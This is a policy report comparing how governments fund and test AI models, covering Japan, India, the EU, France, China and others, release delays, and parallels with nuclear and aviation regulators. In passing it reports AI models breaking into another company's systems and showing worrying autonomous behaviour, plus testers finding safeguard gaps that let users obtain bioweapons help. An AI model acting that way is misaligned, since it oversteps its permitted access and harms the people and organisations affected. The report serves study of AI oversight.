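Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The same month, the ministry started GENIAC, which helps Japanese companies and researchers pay for the computing power to train foundation models. The ministry therefore oversees both the agency that hosts the institute and Japan's main programme for funding AI models, although the Cabinet Office and other ministries also help direct the institute.

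The Japanese institute has concentrated on teaching others how to test. In 2024 it published a guide to the aspects of safety that an evaluation should cover and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Japan AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), groups its main activities into evaluation methods and guides, standards and conformity assessment, international cooperation, and work with industry and society. A company that buys a Japanese model can use the guides to test it for its own purposes, which may help adoption more than a score for the model's hacking ability would.

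But nobody can learn from a guide whether a particular model is safe. The Korean ministry's count in August 2026 included no published Japanese evaluation of a commercial model, although GENIAC has supported many models that the institute could have examined. The institute also can't require developers to submit models for testing. Japan's AI law of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but it doesn't provide for fines.

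Japan is now spending much more on both AI development and testing. The economy ministry's budget for the year from April 2026 included ¥387.3 billion for domestic foundation models, data and AI for robots. Japanese newspapers had reported a plan to give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company to build a large domestic model. Lee Jeong-heon's office says that the testing institute had 31 staff in September 2026 and was to reach 60 by the end of the year and about 200 in the long term. It adds that a supplementary budget raised related funding to more than 80 billion won, or roughly ¥9 billion.

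These figures come from a Korean politician arguing that Korea had fallen behind, so they may overstate Japan's resources. The same list has about $17 million for the US centre, well above the $10 million a year that the Associated Press reported. Still, Japan's institute appears to have about five times as many people as Korea has testing models, and nine times the money. It has published less about individual models than Korea's institute has.

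### India: a small part of a large mission

India put AI safety testing and model funding into one programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute under the mission and, at the same event, invited proposals for Indian foundation models.

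The mission's original budget shows the priorities clearly:

| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | ₹ crore |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563 |
| Innovation centre, which supports foundation models | 1,971 |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 |
| Training and skills | 883 |
| Applications | 689 |
| Datasets | 200 |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 |

Safe and trusted AI gets 0.2% of the mission's budget, which has to support research across the whole field as well as the institute. Computing, models and data together get about 330 times as much.

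The institute gives work to universities and other partners. It has no large testing team of its own and no legal powers. Early safety projects covered subjects such as removing bias, making a model forget data and auditing algorithms. These are useful research topics, and bias matters a great deal in a country with many languages and castes, but the projects do not test the models that the mission funds. The first company the mission chose, Sarvam AI, received the use of 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips to train a model that could handle Indian languages.

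A small central team would be reasonable if its partners tested the funded models as they were released. India controls the subsidised chips, so it could make testing a condition of using them. The shared budget has not yet visibly led to such an arrangement, and has mainly made it easy to see how little of the money goes to safety.

### The European Union: a tester that can fine

The European Commission's AI Office has powers that none of the bodies described so far have. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

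The Office can first ask a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, or if an independent scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must provide access to the model, through a software interface or even the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

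A developer does not need a licence or an official test to release a model, and the Office's strongest powers apply once a model is on the European market. Those powers would have been of limited use in a dispute like the one between the White House and AISI, because a company can delay its European launch. For models already on the market, the Office can require the kind of access that AISI has to request.

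The Office also promotes European AI. Its staff encourage firms and public services to use AI, and help to run the "AI factories", which open public supercomputers to start-ups and researchers. The Office had more than 100 employees by spring 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law*, but that number includes people working on promotion and legal matters as well as safety. The teams are separate units under the same leadership.

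The ratio of the European Commission's funding for building AI models to its funding for testing them depends almost entirely on what is counted. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in evaluating risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. It contributed €20.6 million, about twice as much, to OpenEuroLLM, a project by European universities and companies to build open models for the EU's languages. It also announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", huge computing centres for training frontier models. That fund is about 2,200 times the value of the testing contracts. Neither ratio is a good summary, because the first counts only one building project and the second counts a fund that includes private investment and is still largely a plan.

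The Korean ministry counted no published evaluations by the EU either. The EU's AI Office had only just received its enforcement powers in August 2026, and it may have used the threat of them privately. Its power to fine companies gives them a strong reason to take its questions seriously, but so far that power has produced no more public test results than Japan's guides have.

### France: an investor with a regulator elsewhere

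The French government created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in January 2025. INESIA has no legal identity of its own and is a partnership of existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government team that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, whose main task is to help French business grow.

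The most important of those businesses for AI is Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in it, and the armed forces ministry has agreed to use its models. In late 2023 France also joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves under codes of conduct. The EU still adopted binding rules, but they were milder than the European Parliament had wanted.

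France has an obvious interest in good results for Mistral, and its tester answers partly to an industrial department. But Mistral must ultimately satisfy the AI Office in Brussels, which also oversees its American rivals and answers to a Commission of 27 member states. French officials can lobby the Commission, but they can't instruct its staff as they could their own. EU members are the only countries in this section where a different level of government enforces the rules on the national champion. This separation only partly protects against favoritism, because the Commission also wants Europe to have a successful developer, and Mistral is the leading candidate.

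### Canada, Singapore, Australia and China

Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The federal innovation department hosts it, and much of its research goes through the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council. The institute has no regulatory powers, and a bill that would have regulated high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025. The government's plan for domestic computing power is worth C$2 billion, 40 times the institute's budget, and includes up to C$240 million to help the Canadian developer Cohere buy computing capacity. Cohere has an agreement with Britain's AISI, while Canada's institute mostly funds research, so the British government may know more than the Canadian institute about how Canada's leading model behaves.

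Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety testing body in 2024. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trust in digital technology, and the government then put S$70 million into a national programme for language models that work well in Southeast Asia. Singapore therefore comes closest to spending equally on testing and development, although much of the centre's work was not on AI safety and the government has since promised over S$1 billion for AI research up to 2030. The centre's testers cannot compel companies to cooperate. They specialise in languages and in how AI behaves in products, and a related government programme matches companies that use AI with private firms that can test it.

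Australia gave its new institute A$29.9 million. The institute is part of the industry department, and its job is to assess new models and advise the regulators that already oversee areas such as consumer protection and medicines. It can't penalise anyone itself. The national AI plan of December 2025 emphasised data centres, skills and adoption, and did not include a large public programme to build an Australian frontier model, so the institute has little conflict of interest. Like AISI, though, it has to study models from companies based abroad.

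China has the strictest control before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register services that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet regulator with close links to the Communist Party, runs the system. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and show that at least 90% of a sample of answers were acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so passing is evidence of obedience as much as of safety. China also has a safety association, which links universities and laboratories and represents the country abroad. One of its members, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, both builds large models and publishes studies of frontier risks. The government registered an AI investment fund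 of 60 billion yuan in January 2025. China has shown that a state can spend heavily on models while deciding which ones the public may use.

### What the international network adds

Small testing bodies get some of their methods from one another. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. It first worked on AI-generated content, testing AI systems and assessing risks from advanced models. According to slides from Korea AISI, the network had no settled leadership for months after the change of government in Washington and the Paris summit. In *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), Kim said that by October 2025 Britain was about to take over the leadership, and members were moving from theoretical dangers of foundation models towards security risks such as malicious use.

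The members first jointly tested one of Meta's Llama 3 models, using two testing programs, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. Meta lets anyone download Llama, so no member had to negotiate access. The members mainly wanted to find and remove differences in their testing methods. Two testers can get different results from the same model because they phrase a question differently or judge the answer by different rules.

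Small countries can make a useful contribution by testing models in their own languages. Kim says that the same model can be more or less safe depending on whether a tester asks in English or Korean. An American test may therefore miss a weakness that matters in South Korea, and six Korean specialists can add more by looking for it than by repeating British hacking tests. Kim also wants other countries to accept Korean results, so that companies don't have to take a similar test in every market.

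The network can't force companies to provide models or members to publish results. India and China are not members, so its common methods don't automatically reach two of the largest countries building their own models. Its members also have different goals. Several are funding rival models, and each may be more willing to share its methods than its bad results.

### How much goes to testing, and whether it matters

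The table uses the best available figures for each country. They cover different years, and some testing budgets include research on other subjects, so only large differences between countries are meaningful.

| | Host of the testing body | Testing or safety money | Model-building money | Building money per unit of testing money | Domestic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | State research institute | 27.4 billion won (2027 draft) | 6.149 trillion won (2027 draft) | 224 | Tested national contenders; no named results |
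| Japan | Public IT agency | About ¥9 billion (2026) | ¥387 billion (2026) | About 40 | Published guides, no product results |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | ₹20 crore (five years) | ₹6,734 crore (five years) | About 330 | Research projects |
| Canada | Innovation department | C$50 million (five years) | C$2 billion (computing plan) | 40 | Mostly research |
| Singapore | University centre | S$50 million (from 2022) | S$70 million (from 2023) | 1.4 | Tests of products and languages |
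| European Union | European Commission | €9 million (outside contracts) | €20.6 million to €20 billion | 2 to 2,200 | Legal powers; no published results |
| France | Partnership of state bodies | No separate figure | Stake in Mistral and other support | Unknown | EU enforces the rules |
| Australia | Industry department | A$29.9 million | No comparable programme | None | Few to test |
| China | Internet regulator | Unknown | 60 billion yuan (one fund) | Unknown | Compulsory checks before public release |

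Most of the countries with known figures spend between 40 and 330 times as much on building AI as on testing it. Britain is an exception, as its latest package favoured AISI over its fund for British AI companies. A large ratio can be reasonable, because computing power for training is extremely expensive and testing something usually costs much less than building it. It matters more whether the testing body can do its job, so Korea's five servers are more worrying than its ratio of 224 to 1.

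The ratios also don't predict which governments test their own models. Japan and Canada spend proportionally far more on safety than Korea, but Korea's institute is the only one of the three known to have tested the national contenders. Korea could do this without any new legal power, presumably because teams that want public money and chips have a strong reason to accept a test. India, Japan and Canada also provide or subsidize computing power, and could ask for tests in return.

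In practice, one part of the government has mostly paid for models while another has written guides, funded research or worked on methods with foreign partners. The two have little open conflict, partly because the testers seldom examine anything the builders would object to. India's safety effort looks too small to affect its model programme. Korea's has gone further, but it has six people and its findings stay private, so it is unlikely to change which models the state supports or how much the public trusts those models.

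Publishing test results would be an improvement, and funders are well placed to require it. A grant agreement could oblige a team to let the national tester examine each model and release a summary, after the team has had time to fix dangerous flaws. This would cost little compared with 10,000 chips. However, the ministry writing the agreement would also be embarrassed by a bad result.

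## Whether testing slows model development

A ministry that pays for a domestic model may not want to test it if officials think testing will slow the developer down. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance, a prominent critic of caution about AI, warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said the AI future "will be won by building", from power plants to chip factories. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Richards (2025) called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift".

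Vance was attacking regulation in general, and voluntary testing is much milder. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) also quotes his concession that not all safety concerns "go out the window". But the Trump administration later applied similar reasoning to testing when it withdrew the first version of its 2026 executive order.

According to the argument that testing slows development, a developer that submits a model has to wait for the result, so customers get the model later. Its engineers have to prepare special versions for the testers and answer their questions instead of building the next model. Testing bodies also hire from the same small pool of specialists as developers, and they learn developers' secrets, which could leak. A rival that avoids all this can release its model sooner, win the customers and spend the income on training a better one.

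Each of these burdens may be small, but leads in AI are short. The US centre estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only four to six months behind American models. A 30-day wait before every American release would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that lead.

### Releases that governments delayed or changed

Government testers have changed at least one major release. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users get help with developing biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. The fixes must have taken some work, but there is no sign that they delayed the release.

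In other cases the government's findings came too late to delay anything. OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model on 5 December 2024, and the US centre published its evaluation 13 days later, as Brookings notes. The centre's testers had had access to the model before the release. In 2026, AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week after Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release.

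In June 2026 the US government directly slowed one launch by asking OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, warned that it might be a while before the public could try the model.

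This is the best evidence that government involvement can delay a release, though it is not clearly evidence about testing. The request came out of talks with two White House offices that were worried about cyberattacks. Trump had signed the executive order about three weeks earlier, and agencies had not yet finished the voluntary testing framework. No failed test seems to have prompted the request. Such a preview has no set limit, so it could delay a developer longer than the test.

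Developers' own checks have delayed models longer than any government test is known to have. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was postponing its latest model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for such a capable model, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. OpenAI had slowed a release two months earlier after tests found worrying autonomous behaviour, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026).

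In the 17-day dispute over AISI's access, the White House held up a British test rather than a product. The public may not know about some government delays, because much of the American process is classified. A developer that postponed a launch because of a secret result might give another reason or none.

### What a 30-day wait costs

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If progress is steady, the frontier grows during a wait by a factor of

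2^(days waited ÷ 110)

Over a 30-day wait, the length of tasks the best available model can do grows by about 21%. If it was 27 hours when the wait began, it would be nearly 33 hours at the end.

| Wait | Days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's automated tests at their slowest, with reporting | 14 | 9% |
| AISI's loss of access in autumn 2026 | 17 | 11% |
| Longest review under the US order | 30 | 21% |
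| Anthropic's own delay, announced in November 2026 | 42 | 30% |
| Two 30-day reviews, one after the other | 60 | 46% |
| Longest review in an earlier draft of the US order | 90 | 76% |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If it were 10% shorter or longer, a 30-day wait would mean a loss of between 19% and 23%.

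The meaning of the percentages is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters less at today's time horizons, because the irregularity is mainly in tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

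*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises the more serious problem that models do far worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time, in data from inside OpenAI and Google, with extrapolations of METR's trend. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, customers who wait 30 days for a model miss much less than a 21% improvement in ordinary work.

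Even on METR's figures, 21% is an upper bound on the setback from a 30-day test, because developers spend weeks on their own checks anyway. If a developer needs 25 days for its checks and the government starts a 30-day test on the same day, the test delays the release by 5 days, during which the frontier moves by about 3%. If the developer needs 42 days, the test causes no delay. The test delays the release by the full 30 days only if the government starts when the developer has finished, or if the developer would otherwise have released the model without checking it.

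Testing could overlap with development even more. According to Johnson, outside evaluators including METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. Testers who have followed a model for months should need less time with the finished version. Government testers could work the same way, much as Burnham has suggested for independent experts.

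The delay also doesn't build up from one model to the next. If every model comes out 30 days late, the public is always 30 days behind, using models with time horizons about 17% shorter than without the delay. But the gap is still 30 days after five years, provided that developers keep working on the next model during each wait.

That condition matters a lot because developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. A rule that kept a new model from a company's own engineers would slow development itself, while a rule about release mostly slows sales. Anthropic has accepted some delay in using its own models. It limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train future ones. The voluntary American review doesn't require such delays.

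Amodei goes further, favouring pauses in training when safeguards fall behind. He suggested that a new law could let the US centre decide when a pause was warranted. Under such a law the centre would slow development, because deciding on pauses would be part of its job.

### Engineers, specialists and secrets

Testing bodies do hire staff from developers. CEPA reports that AISI hired leading people from Google DeepMind and other laboratories, and that this helped it win the companies' trust. But AISI had just over 30 technical staff in mid-2024, and Korea's institute has six people who test models, so even if all of them had come from developers, the industry would have lost few people. Staff also leave testing bodies for industry. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. Since companies pay more, competition for staff is probably a bigger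 threat to testing bodies than to developers.

OpenAI doesn't seem worried that testing will slow model development. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and to add scientists who know about cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI competes with the department for some of these scientists.

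The worry about secrets is better supported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A tester with good access can evidently learn things that a competitor would want.

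METR is a private organisation, and it was studying Anthropic's research methods, which are probably more sensitive than a model's answers to questions about viruses. The arrangement also protected Anthropic's secrets. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where it had relied on evidence missing from the report, but readers had to take more of the report on trust. With a government tester, developers also have to consider how well the government protects what they hand over, and AISI's accident in July 2026 won't have reassured them.

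### Rivals who skip the tests

China requires government checks before AI models are released to the public, while American checks before release are voluntary. This weakens the argument from international rivalry, which assumes that developers elsewhere gain by avoiding tests. American officials mostly have China in mind when they make this argument. Chinese developers may still spend less time testing for dangerous capabilities, since much of the required testing covers political content.

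DeepSeek alarmed American investors in January 2025, when its R1 model matched o1, which OpenAI had unveiled four months earlier. The chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Brookings attributes the shock to DeepSeek's low costs. DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on the final training run of the model behind R1, compared with $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. This comparison overstates the saving, because the cost of a final run excludes the experiments that came before it. DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but skipping a few weeks of safety tests could not have cut its costs anywhere near eighteenfold. American testing had not held OpenAI back either, since o1 was on sale before the government published its report.

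Rivalry between companies in the same country is a better reason to worry about voluntary testing. If one developer agrees to wait 30 days and a domestic competitor refuses, the competitor gains a month of sales at the first developer's expense. Amodei evidently feels this pressure. According to Johnson, he hoped Anthropic's delay would push other companies to support a wider halt, and suggested that Anthropic would not stop alone and let them overtake it.

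A compulsory test would remove this disadvantage, because everyone would have to wait. This may help explain why OpenAI changed its position in 2026. In June, Altman asked Congress to fund testing but to reject any requirement for government approval before release. By September, OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also supported compulsory third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

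OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, because its models had broken into another company's systems that summer. And a company of its size can bear the cost of compulsory tests more easily than most of its competitors. Whatever its motives, one of the companies with the most to lose from a delay was asking the government to require some testing.

The US government doesn't consistently prioritize speed either. The administration says America is in a race, but its officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. On 9 October 2026, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times presented this as part of a shift in Trump's long-standing opposition to binding safety requirements.

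### What developers get in return

A developer that learns of a flaw before release can fix it quietly. If criminals find it after release, the developer has to repair a product that millions of people are using, and may have to defend itself in court. CEPA says that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the total number of vulnerabilities in the dozens. These counts are a rough guide at best, because one serious flaw in a safeguard against bioweapons may matter more than ten flaws that let users make a chatbot swear.

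Developers could find many of these flaws themselves or pay a private firm to look for them, but governments can add knowledge of real threats. A developer may know that its model can explain part of a process for making a weapon, while an intelligence agency may know that a particular group has been unable to work out that part. The agency can give testers a better idea of which refusals matter, perhaps without telling the company why.

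Altman's request for more funding is probably the best evidence that developers find voluntary tests worthwhile. OpenAI had been through several by June 2026 and would have had little reason to ask for more if they had slowed it down badly. But Altman was also offering Congress an alternative to compulsory approval, so his request doesn't show that OpenAI would have paid for the tests itself.

Developers would gain more if a single respected test could satisfy every government. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, calls for complementary national and international standards and common measurements. For now, developers risk facing what CEPA calls a "patchwork" of overlapping tests. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have set up institutes since the international network began. Bradley doubts that any single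 outside evaluator could set global standards.

Repeated tests waste staff time even when they run at the same time, but they waste far more calendar time when they run in sequence. Two 30-day reviews take 30 days if they start together and 60 if the second has to wait for the first, and in that time the frontier moves by 46% instead of 21%. The White House's request in September, made in the name of security, would have put British testing after American testing. If OpenAI and Anthropic had also wanted to wait for AISI's findings before releasing a model, the American government would have lengthened the delay.

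### Smaller developers

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that can spare a few people for testing. A test that occupied five engineers for a month would take up 0.25% of that month's engineering time at a company with 2,000 engineers, but 10% at a company with 50. The smaller company may also have only one model to sell, so a month's delay would mean paying a month of salaries with no new income. Many of the developers that governments outside the United States support are more like the smaller company, and testing that hardly affects OpenAI could seriously harm them.

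In practice, few of these companies bear this burden, because testing bodies concentrate on the most capable models. South Korea's institute tested the national contenders only after their release, so the tests can't have delayed that release.

Smaller developers might also gain the most from a free test. OpenAI has its own specialists in biological weapons and can hire more, but a company with 50 engineers may have none. Without a free test, it would have to pay a private evaluator or skip the test. A government could help by lending its testers and computing power, and by testing while the company finishes its own work. It could also ask other governments to accept the result. This would help a small exporter more than a large one, because a small company has fewer engineers to spare for separate tests in each country.

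### Public distrust as a brake

Supporters of testing reply that distrust also slows development, so a government that drops testing to save a month may lose more time to public opposition. The American midterm elections of November 2026 give this some support. Johnson reports that a broad voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence partly defined the elections. Developers need data centres to train and run their models, so local restrictions on building them could delay developers by far more than 30 days.

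Model testing doesn't address common objections to data centres, such as electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Some opponents may cite their bills when they have wider doubts about AI, which a survey could check. But to win over a town, a company would probably do better to pay for its own power lines than to publish another safety report.

The reply works better for national politics. According to Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a new Democratic majority. Voluntary testing may not make people like AI, but if it prevents one serious attack, it could spare developers the much stricter law that Congress might pass within weeks of such an attack.

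## When one government both promotes and tests AI

A government that wants its AI companies to win has a reason to soften tests of their models, hide bad results or aim the tests at foreign rivals, even if testing causes no delay. Governments have already withheld results and aimed tests at rivals. The US centre has stopped publishing, and most of its reports on named models since 2025 were about Chinese ones. As of May 2026, South Korea's institute had kept almost all of its 42 results private. Security and confidentiality agreements may explain some of this, so withheld results don't prove that officials were protecting an industry. Nobody has shown that a government body softened a test, but this would also be the hardest kind of interference to detect, because outsiders can count missing reports more easily than they can tell that a tester stopped looking a week early.

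A government's promotion of AI can corrupt its testing only if the government wants domestic developers to succeed, a bad result would hurt those developers, officials can influence the testers, and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

Governments want their countries' AI developers to succeed, but security concerns sometimes outweigh that aim. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, even though both decisions hurt American companies.

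A bad result may also do less harm than officials fear, because a developer that hears of a flaw before release can fix it. Some alarming results could even help sales. For example, a report that a model is extremely good at hacking may attract security companies and armies. Officials have more reason to hide a finding that a model's safeguards are weak, because it is more embarrassing.

Officials can choose the head of the testing body, set its budget, decide which risks it studies and keep its report private. They therefore rarely need to ask its scientists to change a test result, which the scientists might refuse to do.

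Outsiders could notice a misleading government test of a released model, because anyone can test it too. A private firm found weaknesses in DeepSeek's R1 months before the US centre published similar findings. If the model is unreleased or the test is secret, there may be nobody else to contradict the government's result.

Ministers also leave office before most of the consequences arrive. Suppose a flaw in a domestic model has a 2% chance of causing £10 billion of damage over the next ten years. Publishing the flaw would get it fixed but cost the developer a £100 million contract. The expected damage is £200 million, so the public is better off if the government publishes. But a minister who expects to stay for two years, and counts only the damage expected in that time, would put it at £40 million if the risk is spread evenly. That is less than the value of the contract, so the minister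 would not publish.

### Five questions about independence

Independence is a tester's freedom from those with a stake in the result, both developers and politicians. Five questions help to establish how much of it a testing body has:

1. Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them?
2. Who pays?
3. Can anyone refuse the testers access?
4. Who decides whether to publish?
5. Does the minister who answers for the testers also answer for promoting the industry?

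| | United Kingdom | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Government appoints; no protection in law | Administration appoints; it removed one director after four days | Works within a state research institute under the science ministry |
| Money | Government, with £120 million extra announced in 2026 | Commerce Department, $10 million a year | Government, 8.9 billion won in 2026 |
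| Refusal of access | Yes, and AISI lost access in autumn 2026 | Yes, though the government can put pressure on developers | Yes, and no legal channel exists for tests before release |
| Publication | AISI, as part of the government | White House officials have told the centre to pause reports | The institute, unless the company refuses |
| Same minister for promotion | Yes until July 2026; unsettled since | Yes, and the centre has promotional duties itself | Yes |

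None of the three bodies has much formal independence, yet they behave differently. AISI published an unflattering report about OpenAI while at risk of losing access to the company's models. The US centre, which has similar legal protection, publishes nothing. AISI's freedom seems to rest on habit and ministers' restraint, and a new minister could end it without asking Parliament.

Control over publication probably matters most, because published results let outsiders look for signs of the other problems. For example, if a government dismisses a director after a critical report, outsiders can infer that the report led to the dismissal only if they have seen it.

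Even without political pressure, a testing body that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. The European Union's AI Office avoids much of this problem because it can compel access to models on the European market, but its staff also promote European AI.

### Four regulators that also promoted an industry

The Atomic Energy Commission is the classic American case. A 1954 law required it both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In the mid-1960s, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the commission that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people. The commission kept that estimate from the public until 1973. By then it also faced criticism over emergency cooling. Cooling water had failed to reach the reactor core in small-scale tests, and some of the commission's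 own experts admitted at long public hearings that they had doubts about its safety rules.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The new regulator inherited many of the old commission's staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's work. Critics have since accused it of being too restrictive, and in 2024 Congress told it to update its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

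Congress changed the duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but not its structure. A 1958 law required the agency to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. In February 1996, FAA staff suggested that the agency consider re-examining the airline ValuJet's right to fly. Three months later, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. That autumn, Congress removed promotion from the agency's duties and made safety its highest priority, although the law still required it to encourage the development of aviation.

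Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification on its behalf because it had too few engineers of its own. Deleting a phrase about promotion from the agency's mandate had not fixed that shortage. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging, and Congress then tightened the rules on delegation.

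In Japan, the economy ministry promoted nuclear power and also housed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated it. A 2011 inquiry found that the agency itself had asked power companies to fill public meetings with supporters of nuclear power. A parliamentary commission on the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 found that the agency and the plant's operator had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power to the site. The commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator.

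Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission attached to the environment ministry. Parliament must approve its five members, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The industry's earlier protection had ended up hurting it badly, since Japan ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015. The same economy ministry now oversees both the agency that hosts Japan's AI testing body and the main programme for funding Japanese models.

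The US Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in its royalty programme had taken gifts from oil company employees, and had used drugs and had sex with some of them. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service split into separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety, all of which still answered to the secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the safety office's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

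The reforms worked best where they changed who could dismiss or overrule the regulator, as in Japan. They did less to fix shortages of expertise or change old habits. The effect of separation alone is hard to measure, because each reform followed a disaster or public controversy that would probably have made any regulator more careful for a while.

People remember these cases because they went badly, so a fair estimate of the danger would also need to include regulators that promoted their industry and never had a famous disaster. A double mandate doesn't make failure certain, since American flying became much safer between 1958 and 1996, while the FAA still had a duty to promote aviation.

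### Where the comparison with AI fails

The four regulators could all stop something dangerous, such as a reactor or an airliner, but most AI testing bodies can't block the release of a model. A captured AISI could fail to warn about an unsafe model, but it couldn't license one as a captured nuclear regulator could license an unsafe plant. This limits the damage from capture and gives the industry less reason to attempt it. Both would change if a legislature gave the testers power over releases.

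However, AI testers depend more on the companies than nuclear inspectors, who can enter a plant without the operator's permission. AISI needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

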